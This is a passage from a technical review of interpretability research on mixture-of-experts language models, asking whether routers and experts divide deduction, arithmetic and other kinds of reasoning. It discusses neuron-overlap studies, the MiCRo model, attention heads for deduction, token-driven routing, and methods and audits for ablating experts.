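Social problems mention people and feelings, and physical problems mention objects and materials. Neurons that respond to these words could produce four groups even if they played no part in reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap and again by the similarity of their prompts. They measured how well each sorting matched the four domains with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best text measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and the input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.04.

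Similarity in meaning still accounts for part of the result. In a regression that predicted neuron overlap from shared domain and text similarity, the coefficient for shared domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 when text similarity was measured by individual words, using three different measures. It fell to 0.14 with the sentence measure but was still statistically significant.

The team also ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the same tasks. It solved 77% of the language pairs but only 3–9% of the pairs in each of the other domains. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the division depends on being able to do the tasks. The support for this is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a problem, so its outputs barely reflected the differences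 that attribution patching relies on. A more capable model's outputs might reflect those differences while its neurons still grouped by topic.

### Arithmetic and logic inside one domain

The overlap between the nine arithmetic tasks and the four logic tasks would be the most direct evidence on whether deduction and arithmetic use different neurons. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats use the same neurons, and that mathematics shares more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. Otherwise, their supplement gives averages for formal reasoning as a whole, with 14.2% overlap and a loss of 32.0% when the team replaced neurons from another formal task.

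These averages are compatible with a complete separation of arithmetic from logic. Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, of which only 9 × 4 = 36 combine arithmetic with logic. Suppose those 36 overlapped by just 3.1%, the average between formal reasoning and the other domains. The remaining 154 pairs would then need to average

$$\frac{190 \times 14.2 - 36 \times 3.1}{154} \approx 16.8\%,$$

which is entirely plausible, since many of them are near-duplicates, such as adding two numbers and adding three. The same reasoning applies to the ablation losses. Sorting the tasks into four groups doesn't settle the matter either. If all four logic tasks had landed in the language group and every other task in its proper place, the adjusted Rand index would have been 0.76, close to the 0.78 that the team found.

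Separate figures would also be hard to interpret because of how the logic pairs differ. In three of the four logic tasks, both versions have the same premises, and only the question changes, from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". For example, a model reads "U or W" and "not U", and must choose between W and not W. Both questions require the same inference. Attribution patching would therefore give higher scores to neurons that carry the difference between "right" and "wrong" than to neurons that compute the inference. In the arithmetic tasks, a number changes instead. Low overlap between the two sets of neurons could mean only that numbers and the word "wrong" involve different neurons. A better pair would change a premise so that a different conclusion follows.

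### MiCRo, a model trained to divide

If experts do not separate kinds of reasoning by themselves, developers can try to train them to do so. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes one such design, called MiCRo. It starts from a small pretrained dense model, such as Llama-3.2 with 1 or 3 billion parameters, and turns each layer into four experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Each expert is a copy of the entire layer, including attention, whereas an ordinary MoE model copies only the feed-forward network.

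The first data set was small, with 3,055 problems and worked answers. OpenAI's o1 wrote most of the answers that lacked reasoning steps, and GPT-4o labelled each phrase of an answer with one of the four experts. The project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) describes three stages of training:

1. The team trained only the experts, sending each token to the expert that its label named.
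2. They froze the rest of the model and trained the router on the same data to choose the expert itself.
3. They trained the whole model on a large, general collection of instructions and answers, without labels.

In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the routing stayed almost the same throughout the third stage, although nothing in that stage rewarded the model for keeping the experts apart. Arithmetic questions went mainly to the logic expert and questions about other people's thoughts to the social expert. Early layers sent most tokens to the language expert, whatever the subject.

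In one check of the routing that did not depend on a language model's labels, AlKhamissi and colleagues used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated on several scales for another study. Sentences rated higher for mental states were more likely to go to the social expert, and those about objects and places to the world expert. None of the scales suited the logic expert, so this check did not cover the expert most relevant to deduction and arithmetic.

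### Removing the logic and social experts

With all experts in place, the model with 1 billion parameters solved 34.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 4.6% of those in MATH, a set of competition problems. The larger model solved 57.2% and 13.0%. Removing the logic expert lowered scores sharply on both benchmarks, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. GSM8K provides most of the evidence, because the smaller model's MATH score of 4.6% could not fall far.

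The router sends many mathematical tokens to the logic expert and few to the social expert, so removing the logic expert also disturbs more of the computation. To show that the difference comes from what the experts do, one would also want a social task that fails without the social expert but survives without the logic expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that some groups of questions in MMLU and in BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, depended on different experts, while others drew on several. Removing the language expert hurt most tasks, so a common component still supports the specialised ones.

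MiCRo does not separate deduction from arithmetic. Of the 1,027 problems the team chose for the logic expert, 627 were mathematics, 200 physics and 200 logic. The team associated all three subjects with one brain network, the same one that led Han and colleagues to group arithmetic with logic.

The division did little harm to performance but did not clearly improve it. On GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter MiCRo scored higher than a model with four unspecialised copies of each layer (30.5%) and slightly lower than a dense model (36.8%). The larger versions ranked in the same order. A developer might still want such a division for other reasons, such as being able to turn one expert off.

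MiCRo shows that experts can divide broad kinds of thinking when their training starts with labelled examples, and that the division can last after the labels are gone. Developers of ordinary MoE models don't provide these labels. When Salomone and colleagues removed the experts in one such model, Command A+, most of the apparent modularity disappeared.

### When the experts share their attention

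AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained versions closer to an ordinary MoE model, in which the four feed-forward experts in each layer share one attention step. The same three stages worked much less reliably on these versions. The Llama version with 1 billion parameters developed the intended division, but the Llama version with 3 billion and a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion did not. Two smaller SmolLM2 models divided only partly and often sent tokens to the language expert regardless of topic.

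Different kinds of reasoning may require different information from the earlier text, which an expert without its own attention cannot collect. That would explain why complete layers specialised more readily. But the failure doesn't show that feed-forward experts are unable to divide reasoning. The team used one training recipe with few examples, and another recipe might have succeeded. The four large experts, copied from a dense model, also differ greatly from the 128 small ones in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

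### Deductive steps in attention heads

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) provides more direct evidence that attention matters. An attention step consists of many heads that work in parallel. Each head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them into the current token's vector. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the heads that a model uses to carry out a deduction step by step. They studied five models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose attention is not divided into experts, so every head runs on every token.

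The problems use letters for facts. In one example, O, M, J and F are true, the rules include "If O then U" and "If M then N", and the model must decide whether N is true. A few solved examples in the prompt show how to write out each step. Most tokens in a solution are easy to predict. The models were least certain when deciding which known fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply.

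For each decision, the team wrote a second version of the problem in which a changed fact or rule made another choice correct. They then copied one head's output from the original run into the run on the changed problem. If $\Delta$ is the model's preference for the original choice over the new one, the head's sufficiency score is

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}.$$

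Suppose the preference is 4 on the original problem and −4 on the changed one, and copying the head's output raises it to 2. The score is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, so the head's output restores three quarters of the original behaviour.

In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the outputs of only the 30 highest-scoring heads out of 1,024 restored almost all of the preference when the model was choosing a fact or a rule. For the decision whether to add another fact, copying the same share of heads restored roughly 60–85% across the models. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and this work was spread across more heads, so others could often compensate for a missing one. Some heads contributed to several decisions.

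The team then removed heads by setting them to zero and let the models write complete solutions. Removing the heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the total, reduced the share of correct steps to between 0% and 0.3% in the four dense models. The unmodified Qwen3-8B gets about 65% of steps right, and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%. Removing as many random heads from the same layers did far less damage. The heads involved in choosing a rule were especially important. Removing only these, about 1% of all heads, left three of the models with less than 1% of steps correct and the fourth, phi-4, with 8.4%.

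With the heads removed, the models could often still write something that looked like a deduction. In one problem with invented words, phi-4 had to work out whether Rex, who is a "jompus", is large. Normally it followed the rules from jompus to impus and onwards to the answer. Without the heads, it kept the layout and still copied several new conclusions into its list of known facts, but they did not follow from the rules. For example, it concluded that Rex is a "numpus" from the rule that numpuses are fruity, which does not imply that Rex is one. On the artificial problems, three of the four dense models kept the correct format in about 90% or more of their solutions, while Qwen3-4B did so in only 8.8%.

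### Deduction or looking things up?

These results are good evidence that some attention heads are necessary for deduction, but weaker evidence that they serve deduction in particular. In another example, phi-4 seemed unable to read the information in the problem once the heads were removed. Finding the right fact in a prompt is useful for many other tasks, such as arithmetic word problems whose numbers appear several sentences before the question. Nguyen and colleagues did not test arithmetic separately, but they did test MMLU, where the damage was smaller but still noticeable. They describe the heads as "particularly important for, but not exclusive to, deductive reasoning".

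The study also does not show that deduction takes place only in attention. Nguyen and colleagues left out the feed-forward networks because earlier research had associated these mainly with stored facts, but they acknowledge that the networks may contribute. Han and colleagues examined only feed-forward neurons. A model might use attention heads to find the applicable rule and feed-forward neurons to work out what follows from it, and neither study could have detected both steps.

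In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the team found the same order of decisions as in the dense models. Heads in earlier layers match conditions to known facts, and heads in later layers choose a rule. But the team gives detailed results for solutions written without these heads only for the dense models.

### What the router would miss

Even if attention heads select the rule, the router can appear to respond to deduction. Suppose a head in layer 20 finds "If M then N" and copies it into the current token's vector. The router in that layer then receives the vector and may favour experts that handle letters or conditional sentences. A researcher would correctly find that certain experts run more often during deduction, even though the model had selected the rule before any of them ran. Removing those experts might leave the selection intact and damage only how the model writes the rule down.

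A division among neurons would also be hard to see if the neurons for one kind of reasoning were spread across many experts. Suppose 100 neurons are essential for arithmetic, and each of 100 experts contains one of them. The router might use all these experts about equally for arithmetic, deduction and ordinary conversation, because each contains many other neurons that have other functions. Counts of how often each expert is selected would then show no specialisation. Removing a single expert would remove only 1% of the arithmetic neurons, along with everything else in that expert. Zhou and colleagues found that different neurons within the same expert matter for different domains, which is some evidence for this possibility.

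Attribution patching on an MoE model could show how closely the division of reasoning among neurons matches the division among experts. Researchers would find the top neurons for arithmetic and for deduction in Qwen3-30B-A3B and count how many experts contain them. If a few experts held most of the neurons for one kind of reasoning, the division would follow the experts after all. The method would need adjusting, because changing a number or a premise can also change which experts the router selects. A neuron that was active on the original problem might then belong to an expert that does not run on the changed one, and its score would mix the neuron's contribution with the effect of the router's choice.

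## Whether routing follows the kind of reasoning or the words and topic

Arithmetic and deduction use different words and symbols, so a router that responded only to words and symbols would still send them to different experts, and a record of its selections would look like a division by kind of reasoning. In current models, routing depends on the context as well as the token, especially in the middle layers. But context includes the topic, the particular problem and the writer's style, and none of the routing studies separates the kind of reasoning from all of these.

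### An expert for digits that looks like an expert for arithmetic

Suppose the router selects an expert for 60% of digits and 5% of all other tokens, whatever the text is about. Digits make up 45% of the tokens in a set of arithmetic passages and 9% of those in a set of deductions. The router's overall selection rates for this expert are then

$$\text{arithmetic: } 0.45 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.05 \approx 0.30$$

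$$\text{deduction: } 0.09 \times 0.60 + 0.91 \times 0.05 \approx 0.10$$

The expert runs three times as often in arithmetic, so ranking experts by this difference would probably place it among the top arithmetic experts. The difference disappears when one compares tokens of the same kind.

| Tokens compared | Selected in arithmetic | Selected in deduction |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 30% | 10% |
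| Digits only | 60% | 60% |
| All other tokens | 5% | 5% |

If an expert did respond to arithmetic, the router might select it for 70% of digits in sums but only 30% of digits in deductions, where many digits just number the premises. Comparing digits with digits would then leave a gap of 40 percentage points, which the token itself could not explain. The surrounding words could still be a simpler explanation than arithmetic, because attention has already mixed the neighbouring tokens into each digit's vector, and the router may be responding to a nearby plus sign.

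### Mixtral and OpenMoE

Two analyses from 2024 made many researchers doubt that experts specialise by subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports how often the router in Mixtral 8x7B selected each of a layer's eight experts on different parts of the Pile. The proportions were very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. They differed slightly only for a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems, which the developers attributed to its artificial and limited language. Routing seemed to follow syntax more than subject. For example, the indentation in code always went to the same experts.

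Mixtral also tended to send neighbouring tokens to the same expert. In the middle layer that its developers examined, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24–28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. A thousand tokens from one passage are therefore weaker evidence about routing than a thousand tokens from different passages.

*OpenMoE* (2024) contains a real case of the digit example. In the layer it examines, the tokens sent most often to Expert 21 included the equals sign and the line break. Both are common in code and mathematics, which could explain why the expert received much of that text and looked like a specialist in those subjects. Word fragments such as "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word they belonged to, and the developers concluded that the router chooses experts by token, regardless of context. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture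 of Experts Models* (2024) found that a token's path through the experts predicts its part of speech well in six MoE models.

These results don't transfer easily to models that reason. The OpenMoE model with 8 billion parameters scored 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so it had little reasoning to divide among its experts. Its developers also found no strong link between tokens and experts in Mixtral. They suggest that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one dense network and remained similar, which would also help explain why Mixtral showed so little specialisation by subject.

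Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on GPT-OSS-20B with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. A few experts received far more than a proportional share of code or scientific papers, but most received a mix of text close to the overall mix. The comparison is coarse because each part of the Pile contains many kinds of sentence.

### The same token in different contexts

Later studies found that the influence of context depends on the layer. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repeatedly write a sorting function in C. They aligned the 851 complete programs they obtained and compared the eight experts the model selected at matching positions. The table converts their average Jaccard similarities into approximate numbers of shared experts. Two random selections of eight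 from the model's 256 experts would share 0.25 experts on average.

| Comparison | First layer | Layer 14 | Average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token, equivalent programs | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Same token, different programs | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Different token, equivalent programs | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

On average, changing the program reduces the number of shared experts by about one, while changing the token reduces it by about four. The token therefore affects routing most, particularly in the first layer, and context matters more in the middle layers. The study probably understates the effect of context, since all the programs do the same job. Of the seven types of token, numbers had the least consistent routing. Even when two programs were equivalent, the same number shared only about 5.5 of its eight experts between them, so an expert that responds to digits alone may be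 rarer than the example suggests.

Lasy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to predict which experts GPT-OSS-20B selects. Token identity predicted routing fairly well in layer 4 but poorly in layer 12, halfway through the model. A predictor given only the current token reached F1 scores of 0.47 and 0.30 in those layers, and adding the previous token raised them to 0.54 and 0.36. A predictor using features from a sparse autoencoder, which can reflect the whole preceding text, reached 0.57 and 0.73.

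*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) describes a stricter test that holds the token fixed. A Qwen model answered ten competition problems several times each, and the researchers looked only at the experts that ran as it produced the marker that ends its turn. When they grouped answers by the similarity of these experts, fewer than 5% of an answer's neighbours came from a different problem. The token was always the same, so it cannot explain this grouping. But the router could be separating the problems by subject matter or vocabulary, so the result is not evidence that it separates kinds of reasoning.

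### Words with two meanings

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether meaning itself affects routing in six models, including DeepSeek-R1. Their results helped motivate the search for RICE's "cognitive experts".

The first test kept the word and changed its meaning. One carries camping gear, for example, and sound carries over water. The team took 1,000 pairs of sentences in which a word had either the same sense or two different senses. They asked the model to define the word, began its reply with a fixed phrase that ended in the word, and compared the experts selected for the two sentences. If the model selects $k$ of $N$ experts, two random selections share $k^2/N$ on average. The team corrected the observed overlap $o$ for this:

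$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

DeepSeek-R1 selects eight of 256 experts, so two random selections would share 0.25 experts on average. If two uses of a word share six experts, the score is (6 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) ≈ 0.74.

The second test changed one word and left the rest of the sentence the same. In a sentence that calls a show "glorious", the team replaced that word with either "splendid", which means nearly the same thing, or "notable", which doesn't. They then checked which replacement's experts overlapped more with the experts used for "glorious".

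In both tests, all six models reused more of the same experts when the meaning stayed the same. The differences were statistically significant but small, at most about 0.06 when averaged over layers, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. In DeepSeek-R1, 0.06 would be slightly less than half of one expert out of eight. The differences were larger in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1.

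Each test has a weakness that the other partly makes up for. Sentences that use the same word in different senses tend to be about different topics, so the first test could be detecting topic. The second holds the topic nearly constant, but words with similar meanings already have similar input embeddings, so the router could be responding to the words themselves. Together the tests make it likely that meaning has some influence on routing, but neither compares one kind of reasoning with another.

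### "Wait" and "hypothesis" in DeepSeek-R1

Olson and colleagues also looked for experts tied to styles of thinking. They had DeepSeek-R1 play a simulated laboratory game and recorded the vectors that entered the layer 7 router for 200,000 tokens. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors and picked the feature most active on the word "Wait". The same feature was active on "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which the team interpreted as a pattern of doubt and double-checking. They then listed the five experts that the router selected most often for each of these words. The lists overlapped heavily, and the team concluded that experts "also specialize by thought process".

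In these lists, experts 133 and 136 each appear for eight of the ten words printed for the "Wait" feature, but those words include "notes", "output" and the digit 3. Expert 136 also appears for all ten words printed for a feature connected with "UUID", a type of computer identifier, so it may simply run on much of the text in this game. Ruling that out would require each expert's overall selection rate, which the lists do not include.

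The method also makes some agreement likely because the autoencoder and the router take the same vectors as input. Words that activate the same feature have vectors with something in common, so the router will tend to give them similar scores even if the feature has nothing to do with thinking. Olson and colleagues present this part as a qualitative case study, with no measure of effect size comparable to the one for word senses. Doubt and hypothesis-testing are also closer to step roles than to inference types, so even a firm result would not cover deduction or arithmetic.

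### Why similar vectors reach similar experts

Xi Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation of such overlaps. The router multiplies a token's vector by a fixed matrix $W$, so the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their vectors:

$$\lVert Wh_1 - Wh_2 \rVert = \lVert W(h_1 - h_2) \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

Here $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If two vectors are close together, their scores must be close too, and the router will usually select mostly the same experts. Xi Wang and colleagues prove a tighter limit by measuring distance mainly along the directions in which tokens vary most. They attribute specialisation to how the model arranges tokens in the space of vectors, which they call hidden-state geometry.

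Vectors can get similar scores without being similar. Suppose vectors have three numbers, and a router with two experts uses the first number as one expert's score and the second as the other's. The vectors (3, 1, 5) and (2.9, 1.1, 5) are close and get nearly equal scores. But (3, 1, 5) and (3, 1, −5) are far apart and get exactly the same scores, because the router doesn't use the third number. In five models, Xi Wang and colleagues found that similar vectors had similar scores, but dissimilar vectors sometimes did too. In their abstract, they call similarity of vectors "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but "necessary" is too strong.

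Identifying the information that cannot affect routing is therefore as important as identifying the information that can. Each router in Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 128 experts from a vector of 2,048 numbers, so it can respond to at most 128 independent directions in that vector. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits each vector into a part that can affect routing and a part that cannot. In the middle layers of six models, information about the token's identity, language and position was mostly in the part that cannot. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took a different path through the layers depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in code.

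They also grouped tokens from nine middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B by each part separately. In samples of ten tokens from a group, the groups based on the unread part contained 1.1 distinct tokens on average, so nearly every sample was one token repeated. Those based on the part the router reads contained 4.3, and the tokens tended to share a function. Some of this difference may come from size alone, since this model's router reads at most 32 directions, while the unread part has thousands and so has far more room for details such as the exact word. Still, the result fits the other evidence that routing in the middle layers depends on more than which token comes next. However, a function such as a colon's concerns grammar and layout, which is very different from a kind of reasoning.

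The geometry account also suggests why balancing over small batches weakens specialisation by subject, as Qiu and colleagues found. If a whole batch is mathematical text, its vectors share a "mathematics" component that favours the same experts for every token, so the balancing penalty trains the router not to respond to it. Xi Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with small scores. By the same logic, the router would be freer to respond to features that vary within a text. Calculation and deduction alternate within a single solution, so balancing should suppress the difference between them less than the difference between mathematics and law.

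### Long solutions

Xi Wang and colleagues then tested whether people can interpret routing over long reasoning traces. They ran solutions by 60 models to 30 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament questions through three MoE models and recorded which experts each solution activated. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections, then compared these sets by Jaccard similarity.

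The sets of experts used for two solutions to the same question by different models had a similarity of about 60%, which means sets of equal size would share about three quarters of their experts. Solutions by the same model to different questions were about equally similar. Two attempts by the same model at the same question were much more alike. So in every layer, routing depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which question it answered.

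Style is probably part of the explanation, since each model has its own habits of phrasing and layout. This can distort comparisons between kinds of reasoning when the texts come from different sources. If one model wrote the deductions and another wrote the arithmetic, the difference in routing could come entirely from which model wrote each text.

The result is weaker evidence against reasoning modes than it first seems. All 30 questions are competition mathematics, so every solution is likely to mix planning, deduction and calculation. Even a model with separate experts for each would use all of them in every solution. Averaging over a whole trace hides any switching between those experts. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng instead looked at segments within a trace and found that routing changes with the role of the step.

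### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

The experts that run on a prompt may differ from those that run on the answer. One example is GPT-OSS-20B with the Wimbledon passage. In another, Xi Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as explaining a concept in plain language and in mathematical language. The two prompts in each pair activated nearly the same experts. Once the model began answering, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

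*ELDR* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The ELDR system uses the experts that ran on a prompt to predict which experts the answer will need, and assigns the request to a processor based on that prediction. Over many requests on different tasks and in different languages, expert use on prompts correlated strongly with expert use on answers in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4, and somewhat less in GPT-OSS-120B. When prompts and answers were randomly mismatched, the correlation was only 0.18. The findings are compatible if a prompt reveals the broad task and language but not the style or content of a particular answer.

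Given the same preceding text, a token gets the same vector and the same experts whether the model wrote that text or a person supplied it. Differences in routing between reading and writing must therefore come from the text itself. A question about a proof contains little of the proof, so to learn which experts run during deduction, researchers have to record routing while the model reads or writes the deduction.

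As a partial test, *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) compares the experts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses in its reasoning trace with those it uses in its final answer. The model used a broad range of experts during the trace and fewer during the answer, but the two sets overlapped. Traces are usually much longer than answers, which by itself gives more experts a chance to run.

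### What a successful probe leaves open

A router's only input is the token's vector, so its choices reflect information in that vector. This would also be true in a model with a separate expert for each kind of reasoning, so the geometry account is not evidence against reasoning modes, though it does limit what one can conclude from a probe.

Even a router with random weights would preserve a good deal of the information in the vector, because its scores would be 128 random combinations of the vector's numbers. So it is unsurprising that Wang, Fayyaz and Peng could read step roles about as well from router scores as from the residual stream, even with their checks for wording.

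A probe could identify planning from a layer's router scores even if every expert in that layer did the same thing. Suppose all 128 experts in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B were replaced with copies of a single expert, and the router were left as it is. The router computes its scores before any expert runs, so the scores in that layer would not change, and a probe trained on them would identify planning exactly as well as before. But it would make no difference which eight experts the router selected, because they would all be identical.

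Real experts are not identical, and training can make them diverge. If the router regularly sends planning sentences to certain experts, those experts learn mostly from planning sentences and may become better at the computations such sentences require. A pattern in the vectors could therefore produce a real division of labour, or it could produce experts that have only learned the typical vocabulary of planning. The router's scores would be compatible with either outcome, because they contain no information about what the experts compute.

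The same limit would apply to a like-for-like comparison of deduction and arithmetic, which none of these studies made. If the router sent the same digit to different experts in a sum and in a proof, that would rule out the simplest explanation, that routing depends on the digit alone. It would show that some difference in context affects routing, but not that the selected experts carry out different kinds of reasoning.

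## Whether an expert that is often chosen matters to the answer

A router can select an expert whose output makes no difference to what the model writes, so researchers test an expert's importance by removing it. An audit of three models found that an expert's selection frequency is almost useless for predicting how much damage removing it does at a given token. Selection counts over a whole body of text are more informative, but they miss some rarely used experts that are essential to the model.

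### Ways of removing an expert

Researchers can set an expert's output to zero and let the other selected experts run as before. They can also force its score below all others so that the next-highest-scoring expert takes its place, as in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* and in the steering of planning experts. Or they can replace its output with its average over many tokens.

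A small example layer shows how much the choice of expert matters. It has four experts and runs two per token. For one token, the router gives the experts probabilities of 0.56, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.04, selects the first two and rescales their weights to 0.7 and 0.3. For simplicity, each expert outputs a single number. The first three experts produce 10, 4 and 9 on this token, and expert 1's average output over many tokens is 8.

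| Treatment of expert 1 | Calculation | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 | 8.2 |
| Output set to zero | 0.3 × 4 | 1.2 |
| Output set to zero, remaining weight rescaled to 1 | 1 × 4 | 4.0 |
| Barred, so that expert 3 steps in | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 | 6.0 |
| Replaced by its average | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 | 6.8 |

Setting the output to zero removes everything the expert adds, including any part that is the same for every token. Zero is also an arbitrary value for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, so some of the damage may come from the choice of zero. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part and removes only what is specific to this token. Barring the expert compares it with the expert chosen in its place. Here that is expert 3, which produces nearly the same output, so little changes. If expert 3 produced −5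 instead, the layer's output would fall to 0.4, and barring expert 1 would do more damage than setting its output to zero.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, write the damage from barring expert $j$ as

$$\Delta_j = g_j E_j(h) + \rho_j,$$

where the first term is the lost contribution and $\rho_j$ collects the effects of the new weights and the replacement. In the example, the terms are 7.0 and −4.8, which add up to the drop of 2.2. Liu and colleagues ranked the experts in four models by the full damage and again by the first term alone. The lists of least important experts mostly overlapped by about 95%, and by at least 85% in the worst case. The methods can therefore agree on which experts matter even when they disagree on how much.

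How researchers treat the remaining weights can matter far more. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) disabled the same half of a model's experts in several ways. They measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts a text perfectly and rises as its predictions get worse.

| Treatment of the disabled half | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
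|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 10.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Barred, weights computed as in training | 232.8 | 45.2 | 10.9 |
| Set to zero, other weights unchanged | 798.6 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Set to zero, other weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 16,072.7 | 258,621.6 | 11.5 |

OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite use the router's raw probabilities as weights, which sum to less than 1. Rescaling them therefore makes the experts' combined output larger than it was in training. Qwen3 also rescales its weights during training, and rescaling them after experts are removed does little harm. The "standing committee" study also rescaled the remaining weights in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which may explain part of the surprising 30-point drop it found.

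The choice of test also matters, because an ablation can have little effect on short answers and still ruin long solutions. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) replaced a quarter of the experts in three models with their average outputs. The models kept 92–97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but only 5–65% on GSM8K word problems and at most 17% on writing code.

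### Testing selection statistics token by token

To make a model smaller, developers often delete the experts that look least important in a set of statistics. *From Observation to Intervention*, the audit by Engmann, Adriano and Giese, tested four such statistics in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Two are how often the router selects an expert and the average weight the router gives that expert when it is selected. The other two are the average size of the expert's activation and how much that activation varies.

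For each statistic, the team tested five layers per model at 200 token positions in Wikipedia text. At each position, they considered only the experts that the router had selected there. They set the output of the expert with the highest value of the statistic to zero and recorded how much the model's loss on the next token rose. Then they restored it and did the same with the expert that had the lowest value. If the statistic predicts importance, the first removal should usually do more damage. They expressed the difference as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by its standard deviation:

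$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta L_{\text{high}} - \Delta L_{\text{low}})}{\text{SD}(\Delta L_{\text{high}} - \Delta L_{\text{low}})}$$

The team ran 60 tests, one for each of four statistics in five layers of three models. With so many tests, some will look significant by chance, so the team required a p-value below 0.0025 and agreement with a second test less sensitive to extreme values. None of the 60 met both conditions. The table summarises the 15 values of $d$ for each statistic.

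| Statistic | Average $d$ | Tests with $d$ above zero |
|---|---|---|
| How often the router selects the expert | 0.03 | 10 of 15 |
| Average weight when selected | 0.01 | 8 of 15 |
| Average size of the activation | 0.06 | 14 of 15 |
| Variation in the activation | 0.06 | 12 of 15 |

Engmann and colleagues interpret the mixture of positive and negative values as noise. That fits the two routing statistics, but for average activation size, 14 of the 15 results were positive. This suggests a weak but real effect, though the tests may not be fully independent. Either way, the statistics from a routing record did worse than those that also require looking at what the expert computes.

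As a control, the team ranked the active experts by the weight the router gave them at that token. In OLMoE's last layer, this ranking did predict how much harm removing an expert caused ($d$ = 0.231, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.37). If the differences followed a bell curve, removing the top-weighted expert would do more harm than removing the bottom-weighted one at about 59% of positions. In the other two models, $d$ never exceeded 0.124.

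The team argues from this control that their method could have detected an effect of the other statistics. But the control's result differs less from the others than this argument suggests. The team dismissed an effect of almost the same size, $d$ = 0.222 in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, because its p-value on the second test was 0.036. The control's p-value on that test was 0.019, which also misses the team's threshold of 0.01.

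With 200 positions, $d$ has to reach about 0.22 to pass the threshold of 0.0025, so the audit would miss most small effects. Wikipedia prose also differs from a reasoning trace, where one wrong digit can make everything after it wrong. The audit measures importance per use, because the team compared only experts that were already running and removed one at a single position. If two experts matter equally each time they run, one that runs on 20% of tokens does four times as much in total as one that runs on 5%. Removing the busier expert from the whole model could therefore harm performance more, which would be consistent with the audit.

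### Redundancy among active experts

The predictions are weak partly because removing a single expert usually has almost no effect. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, even removing seven of the eight active experts did little harm on average. The last layer was more sensitive. Removing two experts there raised the average loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct token by about a third.

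A few tokens are affected far more than these averages suggest. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens in the last layer, the rise was at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the correct token's probability to about 7% of its original value or less. In one other layer, that probability fell by at least half for the worst-affected 5%. Engmann and colleagues do not report which tokens these were, but if such tokens are common at the difficult steps of a solution, an average over prose will understate how much the experts matter to reasoning.

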